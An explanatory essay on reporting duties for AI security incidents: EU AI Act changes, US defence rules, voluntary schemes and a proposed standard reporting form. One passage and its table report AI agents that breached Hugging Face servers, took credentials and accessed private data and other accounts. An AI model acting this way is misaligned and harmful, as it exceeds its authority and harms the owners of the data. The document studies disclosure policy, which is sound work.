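The EU's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers any provider that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based.

But the EU's AI Act exempts systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended several parts of the Act in July 2026, including parts of the article that contains this exemption, but left the exemption unchanged. A company that sells the same recogniser to an army and to a mapping firm would therefore have duties under the Act only for the civilian version.

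The same amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems, the category with the strictest requirements. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products.

It is less clear whether the postponement covers the duty to report incidents. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a tracker of digital laws, says that this duty has applied to providers of AI in certain regulated products since 2 August 2026. This may be right, because the duty is in a different chapter of the Act from the postponed requirements. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the postponed chapter, so until they apply, a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system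 to report on.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, whether accidents or attacks. As Bieringer and colleagues explain, the reports go to the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, and to national authorities. Under a draft code of practice that they cite, a developer would have to describe the affected models, the root cause and any fail-safe measures.

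The amendments give the AI Office a larger role. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Office alone will supervise AI systems based on a general-purpose model from the same provider, as well as AI built into very large online platforms. It will also receive serious incident reports. The Office would probably have supervised Meta's support assistant, since Instagram is a very large online platform, but it is unclear whether stolen accounts would count as a "serious incident".

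All of these reports go to officials. The public learns about an incident only if the officials or the company decide to announce it.

### Reporting and security duties in the United States

American reporting rules often depend on what an attacker took or whom they attacked, not on whether AI was involved. Meta notified Nebraska and Maine because the attack affected people's accounts, and the public learned its scale from those notices. Meta would have had no reason to send them if someone had fooled one of its spam filters without reaching any personal data.

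Defence contractors have a stricter duty. They must tell the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center within three days of discovering an incident that affects protected defence information or their ability to carry out critical work. A firm that labels photographs for the reconnaissance drone might well have to report an intruder who altered them. The public would not see the report, because the centre stores it in a secret-level database. GAO found in 2022 that contractors' reports were often late or incomplete. The Pentagon has since begun regular briefings for contractors on how to report, one of the steps that led GAO to close its recommendation on the problem.

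Congress dealt with AI security more directly in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets policy for the Pentagon. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes four provisions that bear directly on attacks:

- Section 1512 requires a security policy for all of the Pentagon's AI and machine-learning systems. The policy must address data poisoning, jailbreaks, counterfeit parts and unauthorised access.
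- Section 1513 requires security standards for buying such systems.
- Section 1533 creates a team to develop a common way of assessing AI models, including testing procedures and security requirements.
- Section 6601 tells the director of the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states.

Another provision adds AI to the Pentagon's cybersecurity training. Together, these measures could help staff recognise an attack on a model, one of the early stages at which incidents are missed. None of the provisions, as the Congressional Research Service describes them, requires the Pentagon to publish the attacks it finds.

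A more general law on sharing information, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, expired on 30 January 2026, and in April Congress was still considering whether to renew it, according to the Congressional Research Service. The law had set up a voluntary process for companies and federal agencies to exchange signs of cyber threats and ways to defend against them. Companies can still talk to each other and to the government, but without that process.

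### Voluntary reports and the details they need

MITRE, which runs the ATLAS collection of attacks, has also announced an initiative through which organisations can share AI incidents voluntarily. The weakness of a voluntary scheme is that the company that reports an attack bears the expense and embarrassment, while most of the benefit goes to others. The AI Risk Database, an earlier MITRE project that relied on submissions, had only four entries in June 2024.

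Even a company willing to report an attack may not know what to include. In *Position*, Bieringer and colleagues propose a standard form, developed after asking twelve experts in security, AI testing and regulation what they would want to know. Its 30 fields cover the AI system (including the model's version, its intended use, and the sources of its data, weights and code), the attack, its cause and the damage. MITRE's scheme is similar but covers the system's purpose, its suppliers and the defences already in place in less detail.

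Two of the fields would help greatly with the counting problems in existing collections. Reporters use one to state whether someone found the weakness in a test or exploited it in a real breach, and the other to state whether there is evidence that somebody caused the incident on purpose. If they filled in both reliably, a researcher could separate attacks from accidents and demonstrations without rereading every case.

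The reports of August 2026 on the Hugging Face intrusion, together with the company's own account, answer many of the form's questions.

| Field | What is public about Hugging Face |
|---|---|
| Test or real breach | A real breach of servers in use |
| Root cause | Two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets |
| Malicious intent | Unclear: the agents pursued the company for days, but OpenAI says it did not intend this |
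| Attacker's access | Any registered user could upload a dataset, and the agents then found credentials |
| Existing defences | A language model that sorts alerts, which detected the intrusion |
| Harm | The agents opened five customer datasets and downloaded four private code repositories |
| Version and origin of the targeted model | Mostly irrelevant, since Hugging Face found no altered public model |
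| Effect on other systems | The agents also entered four accounts on other services |

The form fits this case badly in one respect, because it excludes the use of AI to carry out attacks. Its designers acknowledge that it doesn't yet handle agents or groups of agents. It also has no field for the attacker's identity. A company could complete every field and still omit that about 700 agents had taken part and shared a method. The form has a field for the system prompt of an AI system under attack, but not for the instructions given to an attacking one, and OpenAI left those instructions out of its report.

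#### Trade secrets and other objections

A detailed report can reveal trade secrets. To repeat an attack exactly, a researcher may need the model itself, which could be its owner's most valuable asset. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that a company could identify the exact version of the model without releasing it, or give the details to a trusted third party. They would also let people report anonymously and skip any question. These concessions would probably bring in more reports, but each would make them harder to check.

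Without a standard form for reporting AI security incidents, many would go uncounted, so it would be partly circular to argue that the form is not needed yet because there are so few real incidents. Bieringer and colleagues think that such incidents are not yet widespread, and that this makes it a good time to start collecting them.

Another objection is that CVE, the existing public list of software flaws, could also cover AI, but it would help with only some weaknesses. It works well for Langflow, where a flaw belongs to particular versions of a program that anyone can examine. Researchers already know that most image recognisers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, however, and another entry about this would add little because defenders would still not know whether anyone exploits the weakness.

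The objection that 30 fields are too many is stronger. Pentagon staff often left out even the date of discovery, even though they were under orders to supply it. Bieringer and colleagues call their list an ideal rather than a minimum and are open to a shorter one. A form with only the date, the type of system, the cause, the intent and the harm would be less useful for research, but more companies might complete it.

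### How many attacks three public cases could represent

A handful of public cases, like the totals in the incident collections, is a poor guide to the true number of attacks. Suppose three attacks on one kind of AI system have become public. If owners detect 20% of attacks and disclose 10% of those, each attack has a 2% chance of becoming public, and the three cases imply about 150 attacks. If owners detect 50% and disclose half of those, the chance is 25%, and the three cases imply about 12.

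The three cases fit both explanations almost equally well, so they alone give no good reason to prefer either. If the attacks are independent, the probability of exactly three public cases is about 23% with 150 attacks, each with a 2% chance of becoming public, and about 26% with 12 attacks, each with a 25% chance.

If each attack had a 2% chance of being disclosed, 50 attacks would produce no public case about 36% of the time. With a 25% chance, the probability that all 50 would stay hidden is less than one in a million. A lack of public cases is therefore strong evidence that attacks are rare if owners usually detect and disclose them, and very weak evidence if they don't. How often owners do so has to be established from other evidence.

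A researcher would need separate evidence about detection and disclosure to choose between the figures. Authorised tests can provide the evidence about detection. If testers attack 40 systems and the operators notice 8 of the attacks, the detection rate is about 20%, at least for attackers who behave like the testers. The law for fiscal 2026 protects some of this testing. The Congressional Research Service notes that it bars the Pentagon from eliminating certain test teams without first giving Congress a certification.

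An auditor with access to classified records could measure disclosure by comparing the number of attacks the Pentagon detected with the number made public. The auditor would first need records that show which incidents involved an AI system and how the attacker got in. For about two thirds of incidents in the database that GAO examined, staff had not recorded how the attacker got in.
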